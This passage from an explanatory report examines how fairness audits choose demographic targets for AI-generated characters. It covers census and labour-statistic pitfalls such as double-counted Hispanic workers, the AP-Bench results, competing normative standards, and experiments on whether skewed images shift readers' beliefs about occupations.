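For the Korean personas, raking to the April 2026 register reduced the distance from 1.81 points to 0.73. The largest remaining error in any group was a shortage of about 0.06 points among women aged 19 to 29 in Gyeonggi. The weights stayed between 0.91 and 1.09, so no persona had to represent many others. Raking also made the choice of month much less important. Across the 19 editions of the register, the distance varied by 1.47 points before raking and by 0.27 afterwards.

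Song and Hong also matched the official figures exactly by weighting each of the 204 groups separately, which gave weights between 0.87 and 1.24. This method requires an official figure for every group and at least one persona in each. Their smallest group had 246 personas, but using single years of age produces 2,754 groups, 25 of which had none.

This requirement means weighting cannot correct many of the outputs in earlier sections. If a model makes every character in an occupation a woman, there are no men whose weight a user could increase.

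### Workers who appear in two columns

The choice of categories can create a gap far larger than those in the Korean study. The October 2026 shares for White, Black, Asian and Hispanic workers add up to 114.8 percent because, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Race and Hispanic or Latino Ethnicity* explains, Hispanic workers appear in a race column as well as in their own. The Baltimore profile has the same overlap.

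Language models usually give a character one label. Suppose a model reproduced the October 2026 workforce exactly, person for person, but labelled every Hispanic worker only "Hispanic". To calculate the result, we need to know how many Hispanic people are in each race column. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational employment by race and ethnicity, 2011* (2012) gives 93 percent White, 3 percent Black and 1 percent Asian. Applied to the Hispanic share, which is 21.04 percent to two decimal places, these figures move 19.6 points out of the White column:

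21.04 × 0.93 = 19.6

| | Official share | Share with one label each | Apparent gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.0% | 53.4% | −19.6 |
| Black | 12.6% | 12.0% | −0.6 |
| Asian | 8.1% | 7.9% | −0.2 |
| Hispanic | 21.0% | 21.0% | 0 |

A flawless model would therefore seem to leave out more than a quarter of White workers. The split is from 2011, and the White share among Hispanic people may have fallen since. But the newest table alone shows that the effect must be large, because its columns add up to 114.8 percent, so at least 14.8 percent of workers must be counted twice.

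Double counting in the official figures accounts for a good part of the 31-point White shortfall that van der Linden and colleagues reported. They compared their profiles with official columns that overlap, while the models gave fewer than 1 percent of characters more than one label. Their average gaps are −31 points for White workers, −9 for Black, +17 for Hispanic and +12 for Asian, which add up to −11. The gaps would have added up to zero if both sides had counted everyone once, in the same four groups. This suggests that double counting contributes at least about 11 points, nearly all of it to the White gap.

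The true contribution is probably larger, because the four official columns also omit some workers, such as Native Americans, which hides part of the overlap. The same calculation for the whole 2023 workforce gives 17.5 points, but this is only a rough guide because the 41 occupations are not a cross-section of that workforce. The two estimates suggest that between a third and a little over half of the 31 points comes from the categories, leaving a real shortfall of perhaps 14 to 20 points.

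The size of the correction varies widely between jobs. About half of housekeepers are Hispanic, so double counting alone could produce a White gap of more than 45 points. It explains very little of the gap for biologists, where Mistral's White share was 84 points below the official figure, because Hispanic people were less than 9 percent of biological scientists in 2019. The correction also barely changes the shortfall of Black workers, since the official figures count few Hispanic workers as Black.

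The same overlap undermines another of the audit's findings, that the models almost completely erase mixed-race workers. Van der Linden and colleagues estimated the official mixed-race share by adding up the four columns and subtracting 100, which gave 33 percent for cooks. But the Bureau counts people who report two or more races outside the White, Black and Asian columns, so the excess over 100 percent comes from Hispanic workers who report a single race. The researchers concede in an appendix that the figure mostly reflects Hispanic workers, but a reader of the main text could easily take it for a count of people with, say, one Black and one White parent.

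An auditor can avoid the problem by using figures for White people who aren't Hispanic. The yearly occupation table doesn't include these figures, but the auditor can calculate them from the survey's anonymised individual records, which are public. Alternatively, the auditor can ask the model separate questions about race and Hispanic origin, as the official survey does.

### People whom official figures miss

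Even a full census misses some people and counts others twice. After the 2020 count, the Census Bureau surveyed a sample of households to estimate these errors. It found a net undercount of 5.0 percent for Hispanic people, 3.3 percent for Black people and 5.6 percent for Native Americans living on reservations, and a net overcount of 1.6 percent for non-Hispanic White people and 2.6 percent for Asian people. Correcting for this would raise the Hispanic share of the population from 18.7 to about 19.6 percent. These errors are small compared with most gaps found in audits of language models, but a model that matched the census exactly would still slightly underrepresent Hispanic, Black and Native American people.

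Many countries have no official figure for non-binary people, and the American labour survey records only men and women. Canada's 2021 census counted 41,355 non-binary people, about 0.14 percent of those aged 15 and over. People may be reluctant to give this answer on a government form that someone else in the household fills in, so the true share could be several times higher. An approximate figure is still enough for some purposes. In the personality experiment, 29 percent of the people GPT-4o generated were non-binary, which exceeds any plausible estimate.

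France does not ask about race or ethnicity in its census, and a 2007 ruling by its Constitutional Council bars studies from classifying people by either. French statisticians record nationality and place of birth instead, and some surveys also ask where a person's parents were born. An auditor could compare these figures with the share of characters a model describes as immigrants. But France has no official figure for the share of Black French people whose families have been citizens for generations.

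Censuses that ask about ethnicity can change their categories. Between the 2010 and 2020 US censuses, the share of people recorded only as White fell from 72.4 to 61.6 percent, while the share recorded with two or more races rose from 2.9 to 10.2 percent. The Census Bureau attributed much of this to a redesigned question and new ways of coding written answers. Compared with these figures, a model with unchanged outputs would have seemed to shift from too few White characters toward too many.

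In March 2024 the federal government adopted a standard that may bring a larger change. It merges race and Hispanic origin into one question and adds a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, whom earlier statistics counted as White. Many Hispanic people would probably choose only "Hispanic", as language models do, and much of the double counting would disappear. The October 2026 labour table still uses the old format.

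India's 2011 census counted Scheduled Castes, at 16.6 percent of the population, and Scheduled Tribes, at 8.6 percent, but did not separate the Other Backward Classes from the General Castes. The reference that Seth and colleagues used for those last two categories therefore can't have come from the census alone. Their main finding, an excess of General Castes, depends on that reference.

India's 1931 census was the last to publish figures for all castes. A separate government survey in 2011 asked every household for its caste, but people gave more than 4.6 million different names, and the central government never released the caste totals. Some states have since held their own counts. In Bihar's count, published in 2023, the General Castes made up 15.5 percent of the state's population.

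In April 2025 the national government announced that the next census would record everyone's caste. The main population count is scheduled for February 2027. Until new national totals are available, auditors have to rely on surveys and state counts for the Other Backward Classes. An excess of 40 or 50 percentage points for the General Castes would show up with any reasonable choice among these sources, but a gap of a few points might not.

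## Should outputs match the population at all?

Zheng and colleagues asked six language models to create a fictional chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Depending on the model, 77 to 100 percent of the characters were women. Women are 33.0 percent of actual American chief executives and 49.8 percent of residents, and an equal split would be 50 percent. Every model overrepresented women by all three figures, by at least 44 points for the first and about 27 for the other two. A model that produced 40 percent women would overrepresent them by the first figure and underrepresent them by the other two. Someone who wants fiction to make up for decades of male executives might consider 77 percent a success.

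Examining the outputs can't settle which figure is the right standard. More accurate statistics wouldn't help either, since nobody disputes the percentages. Zheng and colleagues call this the missing-target problem.

They also looked for an answer in 13 existing definitions of fairness in machine learning, but none specifies what percentage of the executives a model invents should be women. Most of the definitions concern decisions about real people. Equality of opportunity, for example, requires a bank to approve the same proportion of creditworthy applicants from every group. Invented executives haven't applied for anything, and their only qualifications are the ones the model gives them, so there are no approval rates to compare.

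Researchers mostly choose a standard without arguing for it. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, reviewed studies of image generators and found that some aimed for equal shares for each group and others aimed to match official statistics, largely without defending either choice.

### Four decisions before a target exists

Zheng and colleagues break the choice of a target into four decisions. The right-hand column gives their own answers, applied to the chief executives.

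| Decision | Answer for the chief executives |
|---|---|
| What do repeated outputs distribute, and for what use? | The possibility of appearing as a chief executive in a depiction of present-day America |
| Whose representation counts? | People who live in the United States |
| How much weight does each of them get? | The same as everyone else |
| Which source measures the resulting shares? | United Nations population estimates |

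The second decision needs the most argument, because an evaluator has to name a relationship, such as living in the country or holding the job, and explain why it gives people a claim to representation in this use of the model. The accuracy of a table isn't enough to justify matching it. A census and a tally of characters in Hollywood films can both be accurate, but a model that matched the tally would reproduce Hollywood's casting patterns.

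The third decision converts counts of people into percentages. If each of N residents has the same weight w, a group with n members has a weight of nw out of a total of Nw, so its target is n/N, its share of the population. The calculation doesn't include the job, so the target is the same for nurses, engineers and chief executives. Someone who wants a different target for each job has to change one of the earlier decisions.

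According to Zheng and colleagues, a large distance from the target shows unfairness only if two further premises hold. The first is that unfairness in who appears consists of distance from a fully justified target. The second is that the measured score approximates that distance well, which requires a large enough sample, a source that measures the right population, and no better-justified target that the evaluator overlooked. More runs can help only with the sample. The researchers don't claim to have ruled out every rival target, so they report distances and don't call any model unfair.

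The first premise can also be questioned. The score counts only characters whose group the text states in a usable form. Suppose 29 of 30 stories from one model include a character's ethnicity, compared with 20 of 30 from another. The models get the same score if the stated ethnicities have the same mix, even though readers of the second model's stories meet fewer characters with a stated ethnicity.

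Researchers may also need to decide how close is close enough. Smith and colleagues distinguish "target fairness", in which researchers state an ideal and measure the outputs' distance from it, from "threshold fairness", in which they also set the largest acceptable distance in advance. They consider the first adequate for exploratory work. Anyone who certifies a model as fair needs the second, because otherwise any reduction in the gap could be counted as success.

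### How much the standard changes the scores

Zheng and colleagues applied their answers in a benchmark called AP-Bench. Six models each wrote about six kinds of worker in 12 countries, in two formats and with two kinds of prompt, 30 times per combination. Each model produced 8,640 texts, for a total of 51,840. The main results come from prompts that required the model to state the character's gender, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation.

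The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from resident shares. The overall score gives equal weight to the three attributes shown. The last column compares the same texts with equal shares for every category instead of resident shares.

| Model | Ethnicity | Religion | Sexual orientation | Overall, resident shares | Overall, equal categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.578 | 0.330 | 0.776 | 0.561 | 0.493 |
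| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.599 | 0.264 | 0.933 | 0.599 | 0.558 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.380 | 0.231 | 0.913 | 0.508 | 0.462 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.564 | 0.244 | 0.854 | 0.554 | 0.486 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.511 | 0.336 | 0.821 | 0.556 | 0.487 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.574 | 0.344 | 0.901 | 0.606 | 0.536 |

The overall scores, from 0.508 to 0.606, are very large. In total variation distance, 64 to 72 of every 100 characters would have to change category to match the residents. Sexual orientation contributes much of this difference. In the six countries with usable data, 94 to 98 percent of people are heterosexual, but the scores imply that fewer than a quarter of GPT-5.6's characters were, and fewer than a tenth of Claude Sonnet 5's. The prompt was probably a large part of the reason, since writers mostly state an orientation when it is unusual, and an instruction to state one may make a model more likely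 to choose an unusual one. Without sexual orientation, the overall scores would range from 0.31 to 0.46.

When outputs are compared with an equal split across categories instead of the real population, the overall scores fall by only 0.04 to 0.07, but individual scores change by 0.28 to 0.36 on average. These changes go in both directions and largely cancel. A likely reason is that a model with very few heterosexual characters is closer to an equal split of four orientations than to the real population, while a model that makes most Egyptians Muslim is further from an equal split of seven religions. With a tolerance of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, between 12.8 and 40 percent of the comparisons passed under one standard and failed under the other, depending on the model and the tolerance.

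A smaller change in the standard can also affect the ranking. When Zheng and colleagues used a blend of 80 percent resident shares and 20 percent equal shares for every category, Llama moved ahead of Kimi, and Qwen moved ahead of Claude. All six models fitted best when equal shares made up about 60 or 70 percent of the blend. Nobody has proposed that blend as an ideal, and the good fit is no reason to adopt it.

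### Do invented people owe anything to real ones?

Every standard that sets each demographic group's share of a model's fictional characters depends on the assumption that real people have some claim on how the model distributes them. This isn't obvious, because a novelist who writes only about Norwegian fishermen wrongs nobody, and readers who want other characters can choose other books.

One reply is that a few models produce text for hundreds of millions of people, so a pattern in one model's output is more like a broadcaster's policy than an author's taste. The BBC's charter, for example, requires it to reflect and represent the diverse communities of the United Kingdom, though it sets no percentages. But the BBC has that duty because of its charter and public funding, and AI companies have made no comparable agreement.

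It is also hard to say what a resident loses when a model's characters come from other groups. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished between standing for people by resembling them and acting on their behalf. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) connects her account of "representativeness" with the first of these, descriptive likeness. A fictional executive can't vote or lobby for anyone, so it can represent people only by resembling them. But people resemble each other in countless ways, and auditors don't check traits such as handedness or coming from a small town. The usual reason for checking sex, ethnicity and religion is that people have been excluded on those grounds. That reason concerns harm, and there is no reason to expect harm to be proportional to a group's size.

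Zheng and colleagues make the modest assumption that if a kind of person lives in a country, treating them as incompatible with a role there requires a justification. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish that outputs should match the population's exact proportions, because a model that makes 20 percent of its chief executives women is not treating women as unable to run companies.

People who want outputs to match the population figure of 49.8 percent need to give each resident equal weight. They justify this with a presumption of equality that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described in the 1950s. Berlin observed that someone dividing a cake among ten people has to explain the division only if the shares are unequal. This presumption is reasonable when the people have a claim to the cake, but it is disputed whether each resident has a claim to a share of a model's characters.

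The researchers can reply that 20 percent also needs a justification. This answers someone who prefers another number, but not someone who thinks fiction needs no number as long as nobody is excluded.

"Representative" can mean several things besides proportional. In 1979 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller catalogued what people mean when they call a sample representative. Some mean a miniature of the population, others a typical case, and others a set that covers the population's variety. Matching outputs to each group's share of residents fits the first meaning. A model that always portrays the most common kind of nurse fits the second, and a rule that every group must appear sometimes fits the third.

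### The case for resident shares

If a public has a claim to be represented in outputs, using each group's share of residents as the target has advantages. The target doesn't depend on who managed to get a job. It applies to each job separately, so a model can't meet it by balancing female nurses against male engineers. It also doesn't depend much on how statisticians draw categories. If a census splits one group into two, the new targets add up to the old one.

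Using the same target for every job gives absurd results in some cases. About 64 percent of Americans are Christian, but a model asked to invent American rabbis shouldn't make 64 percent of them Christian. Zheng and colleagues can handle this case because they presume equal weights unless there is a relevant reason to depart from them, and a rabbi's religion is part of the role, while an engineer's sex is not. The presumption gives no clear answer for roles such as gospel singer or owner of a Korean grocery, which have no ethnic requirement but for which few readers would think ethnicity irrelevant.

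Evaluators may also disagree about which population to use. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of eight image generators, compares generated faces with the world population, which it classifies as about 11 percent White. Three of the models made more than 80 percent of faces White. A model at 85 percent would be 74 points above the world figure but only 27 points above the non-Hispanic White share of the United States population. For a prompt that names no country, the relevant population might also be speakers of the prompt's language, the intended audience or the product's users. Zheng and colleagues list these alternatives without ruling them out. They concede that an evaluator could declare whichever use gives a convenient result, but hope that publishing the declaration will at least let others contest it.

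A harder problem is that population shares also reflect past injustice. Native Americans who report no other race and no Hispanic origin are 0.7 percent of American residents, partly because of centuries of killing, disease and displacement. If fictional characters match resident shares, they reproduce the effects of that history. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that migration and borders are products of history, but answer that people don't have to be hired to live in a country, as they do to become chief executives. This is a good reason not to base the target on who gets hired, but it doesn't show that resident shares are free of the same fault.

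### Should a model copy the workforce?

The argument for using current job-holders is realism. "A chief executive in the United States" sounds like it describes someone who has that job, and two-thirds of those people are men. If a novelist is writing about a woman's isolation on a company board, a model that fills the board with women is unhelpful. Van der Linden and colleagues mention a related worry, that making a skewed occupation look balanced can be a "surface fairness" that obscures deeper disparities.

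Users may also want realism. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, found that participants preferred real gender proportions and that ideals such as a uniform split had little influence on how they judged a set of images.

Zheng and colleagues object that the workforce results from a long process whose fairness is in question. They adapt a model by Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, who studied decisions about real people. In this model, people are born with a certain potential, which upbringing and schooling turn into abilities. Tests and credentials measure those abilities imperfectly, and employers then decide whom to hire. Differences between groups can enter at every step. Nobody can tell from the 33 percent figure how much of it comes from preferences, schooling or discrimination, so adopting it as a target means accepting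 their combined result as the norm.

A defender can answer that depicting something isn't endorsing it, just as a novelist can write about war without recommending it. Zheng and colleagues accept this, and they would allow workforce figures if someone said the purpose was to reflect the workforce, as in a labour-market simulation. The remaining dispute is over the default for a user who hasn't stated a purpose. Portraying an individual realistically also requires much less than portraying group shares realistically. A story with a female chief executive is realistic, and so are ten such stories by ten different users.

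The argument from realism often moves from what is to what ought to be without justifying the step, a habit David Hume criticised in the eighteenth century. The fact that 33 percent of chief executives are women doesn't imply that 33 percent of invented ones should be. That conclusion needs another premise, such as that fiction should reflect the workforce, which a labour survey can't establish. The same applies to resident shares and surveys of what users like. Richter and colleagues themselves say that knowing what users expect doesn't determine what is ethically appropriate.

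Some auditors use labour statistics as a reference point without claiming that models should match them. Van der Linden and colleagues call the statistics "a descriptive baseline rather than a normative ideal" and warn that copying them can make inequality look natural. Gadhia and colleagues also say that models don't have to match them. But such studies can be less careful in their wording. Van der Linden and colleagues, for example, also write of "distortions" and "near-erasure", which most readers will take as complaints. Smith and colleagues see a similar tension in the occupational audit by Naik and Nushi, who present their work as a study of bias but interpret the results against an external benchmark. A gap between a model's outputs and the workforce is worth reporting whatever one thinks of the workforce's makeup, but calling the gap a fault also requires the premise that outputs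 should match the workforce.

In AP-Bench, which characters look unusual depends on whether they are compared with residents or job-holders. When prompts for six American jobs didn't mention gender, the sex ratios of all six models' characters were somewhat closer to that of residents (average divergence 0.15 to 0.28) than to those of job-holders (0.21 to 0.33). These averages combine jobs with opposite results. A set of nurses who are all women is much closer to the nursing workforce than to residents, but a set of engineers who are all women is 50 percentage points from residents and about 85 from the engineering workforce.

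### An equal share for every category

Giving each group an equal share requires no population data. It also avoids reproducing the effects of history, such as discrimination in hiring or the destruction of a people. If the prompt gives no reason to prefer one group, an even split seems the natural way to show no preference. For men and women, an even split also nearly matches the population, which may be why people so often accept "50/50" without comment.

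With other attributes, equal shares depend on how many categories there are. With three groups, each gets 33 percent. If a statistician splits one of them in two, each of the four gets 25 percent, and the people in the divided group go from 33 percent to 50 percent although nothing about them has changed. Philosophers of probability recognise the same problem in the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them, because the probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

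An equal split between ethnic groups gives different results in different countries because their official categories differ. The census of England and Wales has five broad ethnic groups, one of which is Asian, so 20 percent of characters would be Asian. The Canadian classification in AP-Bench has 13 categories, seven of which are Asian groups such as Chinese, Filipino and Korean, so 54 percent of characters would be Asian. The category for everyone who isn't a "visible minority" holds 73 percent of Canadians but would get less than 8 percent of characters.

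An equal split gives stranger results for religion. In the source that Zheng and colleagues use for Egypt, 95 percent of people are Muslim and nearly all the rest are Christian, but the table has five more categories. An equal split would put 71 percent of Egyptian characters in those five, which together round to zero percent of the population. Equal categories give each member of a small group more weight than each member of a large one. If one group is 70 percent of a country and another is 10 percent, a member of the second counts seven times as much as a member of the first.

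In some settings, groups have claims as groups. Belgium's constitution requires equal numbers of French-speaking and Dutch-speaking ministers, apart from the prime minister, although Dutch speakers are the majority. The two communities agreed to this rule in a political settlement that also fixes which groups count. An auditor who divides characters evenly among the rows of a census table has no such agreement to rely on. A defender of equal shares could choose the categories for a stated reason, such as a history of exclusion, but that reason would then justify the target, and the equal split would add little to the justification.

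### A minimum for every group

A minimum sets a level that no group's share should fall below, instead of a target share for each group. This suits the concern with "symbolic annihilation", which is about absence and has little to do with whether a group gets 11 or 13 percent. Auditors can also use a minimum when population statistics are poor. They don't need an exact count of Muslims in India to see that Muslims should appear in more than a handful of stories.

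Zheng and colleagues point out that a minimum share for each group isn't a distribution anyone can score without specifying the groups, the level and how to assign the remaining characters. A minimum of 5 percent can cover at most 20 groups, and with 20 it becomes an equal split.

It is also difficult to decide who should see the group. A group with a 1 percent share will appear about ten thousand times in a million outputs, but a user who requests 30 characters has only a 26 percent chance of seeing anyone from it. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require a share of about 9.5 percent, and at most ten groups could have a share that large. A minimum share can therefore keep a group present in a model's output as a whole, but it can't make every small group visible to every user.

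The Bechdel test, the best-known minimum in film criticism, does not depend on the share of characters who are women. Under the test, which comes from a 1985 comic strip by Alison Bechdel, a film passes if it has at least two women who talk to each other about something other than a man. The test is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure whether the film is good or treats its women well. One can expect roughly the same of a minimum for language models, which can detect near-absence, while other problems require other methods.

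### Deliberate correction

Others want outputs to show some groups more often than their share of the population would suggest. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge made a careful version of this argument for parliaments in 1999. She held that choosing representatives from a particular group is worthwhile in some circumstances, such as when people have historically questioned the group's ability to rule. Some of her reasons don't apply to fiction, because a character can't speak for constituents who distrust people outside their group. Her point about ability still applies, because a story can show a woman in charge, whoever wrote it.

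There is some evidence that pictures can have this effect. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) reports experiments in which participants who saw sets of pictures that were half women gave less biased answers than those who saw none. This supports a balanced set, but doesn't show that 77 percent would be better than 50.

The general wish for correction doesn't determine a target. Zheng and colleagues write one family of corrective targets as

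target share = (weight × population share) ÷ (sum of weight × population share over all groups)

where a weight above 1 raises a group. To take a group from 10 to 30 percent while the others keep a weight of 1, the weight has to be about 3.9. The same weight would take a group from 40 to 72 percent. For American women, a target of 77 percent corresponds to a weight of about 3.4. Someone has to say why it should be 3.4 and not 1.5, which groups should receive an increase and which should make room for it.

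Giving every small group extra representation is a poor rule, because small groups aren't always disadvantaged. White people are 7 percent of South Africans, and under apartheid they excluded everyone else from power. A group can also be a minority in the country but a majority in the region where a story takes place.

Overrepresentation also has drawbacks. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research on "diversity washing", in which an organisation signals more inclusiveness than its numbers support. A company could do this by illustrating its website with invented staff, without lying about any real person.

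A defender of correction can answer most of these objections with a plan that names the group, the harm, the size of the increase and a review date. Nobody has published such a plan for any of the six models in the chief executive example. The same shares of women could come from a deliberate policy, a general adjustment toward diversity that ignores the job, or an accident of training, so the shares can't show that the models are correcting anything.

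### Fidelity to a time and place

Some prompts name a setting in which the demographic makeup of a group is a known fact. Van der Linden and colleagues recall that Google's Gemini image generator depicted Nazi soldiers as people of colour, which almost everyone regarded as a mistake. In such a setting a single output can be implausible, whereas a present-day Baltimorean could plausibly be of any ethnicity. Objecting to the soldier pictures therefore requires only knowledge of the setting, not a target distribution.

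Matching historical proportions across many outputs is a more doubtful aim. If a model generated NASA mathematicians of 1961 in proportion to the actual staff, most users would never see a character like Katherine Johnson, a Black woman who calculated the flight path of the first American in space. A writer may want such a character because she was an exception. People's sense of historical accuracy also often comes from earlier fiction. By common estimates, as many as one in four cowboys in the American West were Black, which few viewers of classic Westerns would guess. A standard of accuracy has to rest on the historical record, but for many places and periods that record contains little about the people whom later writers left out.

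Local settings raise the same issues on a smaller scale. Zheng and colleagues give the example of "a doctor serving an impoverished district" and note that it links the character to a social position as well as a place. The district's residents, the doctors who work there and the country's doctors as a whole could all be relevant. The researchers say they have no general rule for combining such claims. For a prompt like this, a range of acceptable demographic mixes is easier to defend than any single one.

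### Doing without a target

The remaining option is to set no target shares and look at how a model portrays the people it writes about, since many harms have nothing to do with counts. In the school stories Shieh and colleagues studied, for instance, the many characters named Maria raised the number of Hispanic names, but nearly all of them were students who needed help.

A group can appear more often and still be portrayed badly, as media scholars recognized long ago. In 1969, Cedric Clark proposed that minorities on television pass through stages, from absence to ridicule, then to roles as upholders of the law, such as police officers, and finally to the full range of parts. A group's share can therefore rise while its members are still ridiculed or limited to a few kinds of role. Gaye Tuchman's concept of the "symbolic annihilation" of women also covered both absence and portrayals that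 trivialized or condemned them.

Smith and colleagues make a similar point about image generators. A model can split its images 50/50 between two groups and still serve one of them badly. Their survey includes a kind of fairness called performance parity, which requires a model to work equally well for each group, whatever each group's share of the images. For instance, its pictures of female engineers should be as good and as faithful to the prompt as its pictures of male engineers.

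If auditors ignore shares entirely, they can miss groups that the model leaves out, because they can't examine the portrayal of people who never appear. If a model wrote no Muslim characters in a thousand Indian stories, a review of its Muslim characters would find nothing wrong. An auditor could add measures that need no target, such as entropy or the number of groups that appear. Zheng and colleagues consider these useful for description but warn against simply preferring more spread, because entropy is highest when all categories have equal shares. That preference would make an equal split the target again, and each group's target share would depend on how many categories there are.

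An auditor can instead report that a group is almost absent, or that one group fills nearly every place in a job, and ask the developer for a reason. This assumes only that shutting people out of a role needs justification. That is enough to question a model that makes every American chief executive a woman, without deciding between 33 and 49.8 percent. It gives little reason to question a model at 40 percent, and that restraint seems right for open-ended fiction. The census or the workforce can still be the proper target when a user asks for a copy of one, as with simulated populations.

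In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) leave the choice to the user. Users of their system for image generators declare a target, such as an equal split or a set of official statistics, and the system records it and measures how closely the pictures match. Nizam and Davis don't claim to know the correct target, and they accept that a user may declare a biased one. Their approach makes the choice visible, which most audits don't do. But the system still needs a default for users who declare nothing and for prompts that no official statistics cover, such as "a happy person". It normally splits those pictures evenly among six skin types. Most people who ask a chatbot for a story will never declare a target, so the developer's default determines who appears in it.

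## Do skewed shares change what readers believe?

If readers learn who does which job from invented characters, a skewed set can mislead them even though no single character is an error. Experiments with pictures support this, but most measured effects are small, and researchers usually measured them right after people saw the pictures. There is less evidence for text. Experiments with language models have mainly tested what people write with a model's help, not what they believe after reading its stories.

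### Eight pictures and a second guess

The best-known experiment is in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015). The researchers first audited Google's image search, using the top 100 results from July 2013 for each of 45 occupations. For a job with equal numbers of women and men, about 45 percent of the pictures would show women. The gap was much larger for some jobs. Women made up 11 percent of the people in results for chief executives but 27 percent of actual chief executives, according to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015). The results also seemed to exaggerate the differences between jobs slightly, though the evidence fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

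To test the effect on beliefs, the researchers asked American participants what percentage of workers in a job are women. Two weeks later the same people saw eight pictures of workers in that job, in a gender mix that the researchers had chosen, and estimated the percentage again. In percentage points, the average relationship was

second estimate = 7.4 + 0.80 × first estimate + 0.07 × women's share of the pictures

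Suppose someone first answers 20 percent. The formula predicts a second answer of 23.5 percent after eight pictures of men, 27 percent after an even mix and 30.5 percent after eight pictures of women. Seeing all women rather than all men therefore raises the predicted answer by 7 points, though the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 to 12 points. The predicted answer rises even after eight pictures of men, probably because low first guesses tend to drift upward when people guess again.

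The 7 percent shift often quoted for this result is a percentage of the skew, so a set that is 30 points off would move estimates by about 2 points. The two-week gap came between participants' first answers and the pictures, so that they would not simply repeat those answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasted even a day.

Participants were already well informed, as differences between the real shares accounted for about 72 percent of the variation in their first estimates. People probably rely more on pictures when they know nothing about a job, and experiments by Vlasceanu and Amodio are consistent with this. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, three groups of 130, 137 and 128 people saw fake Google results for little-known professions. Those who saw more gender-balanced results were more likely to think that women dominated the profession, and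 they chose to hire more women.

### Stereotype, reality or balance

Kay and colleagues described three ways to set the gender mix of search results. A stereotype model exaggerates the existing majority in each job, a reality model matches the labour statistics, and a balanced model shows women and men in about equal numbers. The researchers didn't recommend one, but expected the reality model to make people's estimates more accurate over time and the balanced model to weaken their stereotypes.

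They also asked participants to rate the quality of sets of eight search results whose gender mix varied from all men to all women, including equal shares and labour-force shares. Participants gave higher ratings to sets with more people of the gender that holds most of the jobs in that occupation. For a job that is 20 percent female, the published regression implies that the odds of a higher rating were roughly a third lower for an even mix than for the real proportions, and that an all-male set would be rated highest. But the regression assumes that ratings rise or fall steadily with the share of women, so it could not have detected a preference for the real proportions over both an even mix and an all-male set.

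A balanced share can also hide unequal portrayals. Raters judged people in the search results to be more professional and competent when their gender matched the majority in the job. The researchers named this the "sexy construction worker problem", after the sexualised pictures of women in the results for that job. Adding more such pictures would bring the share of women closer to half without showing many women at work.

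### Lower estimates are not always better ones

The experiments in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* are more relevant to AI than the search studies because they used generated pictures. Each participant saw six pictures and then estimated, for example, what percentage of American accountants are men. Some saw six men, and others saw three men and three women. Compared with a separate group of 135 people who answered each question without seeing pictures, people who saw only men gave higher estimates and people who saw the even mix gave lower ones. Telling participants that the pictures came from AI instead of an artist made no significant difference, so a label would probably not protect readers from a skewed set.

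For race, participants saw either six White people or one person from each of six groups. The mixed set lowered estimates of the White share of chefs, dietitians and journalists, while the all-White set had no significant effect. The researchers call the lower estimates less biased, but they did not test whether they were more accurate. The mixed set was about 17 percent White, while official figures for 2023 count 76.5 percent of American workers as White. In a job with a typical mix, the mixed set could correct people who overestimate the White share but mislead those who already have it right.

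With the same design, what participants saw also affected their beliefs about people within a group. Participants who saw six bearded Middle Eastern men gave higher estimates of how many Middle Eastern men have beards, and those who saw varied facial hair gave lower ones. An audit of ethnicity alone would have scored both sets as 100 percent Middle Eastern.

### Pictures had an effect where news text did not

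Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, compared pictures with text. They first matched 685 occupations to American labour statistics for 2019. On a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), the occupations averaged 0.08 in the statistics, or 54 percent men, and 0.15 in Google's images, or 57.5 percent men. In Google News, the words used near each occupation leaned towards neither gender on average.

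In the experiment, 423 Americans searched Google. One group looked for pictures of occupations, another looked for descriptions of them in the news, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation, on the same scale. The picture group's ratings were on average 0.06 further from neutral than the control group's. If we read the scale as a share of workers, that is about 3 percentage points. The news group's ratings were almost identical to the control group's.

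This doesn't show that text is harmless, because the study could confidently rule out only text effects larger than about 0.11, nearly twice the effect it found for pictures. News descriptions also often omit a worker's gender, which stories by current language models nearly always reveal. Among participants whose text or picture showed a gender, those with pictures still gave stronger ratings, at 0.41 compared with 0.35. But participants chose what to upload, so some of this difference may reflect beliefs they already held.

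The study also found the only evidence in these experiments that an effect lasts. Participants took a test that measures how quickly they pair men with science and women with the liberal arts. Three days later, the picture group still showed a stronger association than the control group, but the news group did not. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive because psychologists dispute the test's reliability and its scores varied more across the team's own studies than the direct ratings did.

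### Women who are too young

A set of characters can match the census on sex and still mislead readers about age. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined about 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women looked younger than men across occupations. The American census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. The researchers had no census figures that combined age and gender for individual occupations, so they compared broad industries. In production and in services, women were older than men in every census year the researchers checked, but looked younger in Google's images.

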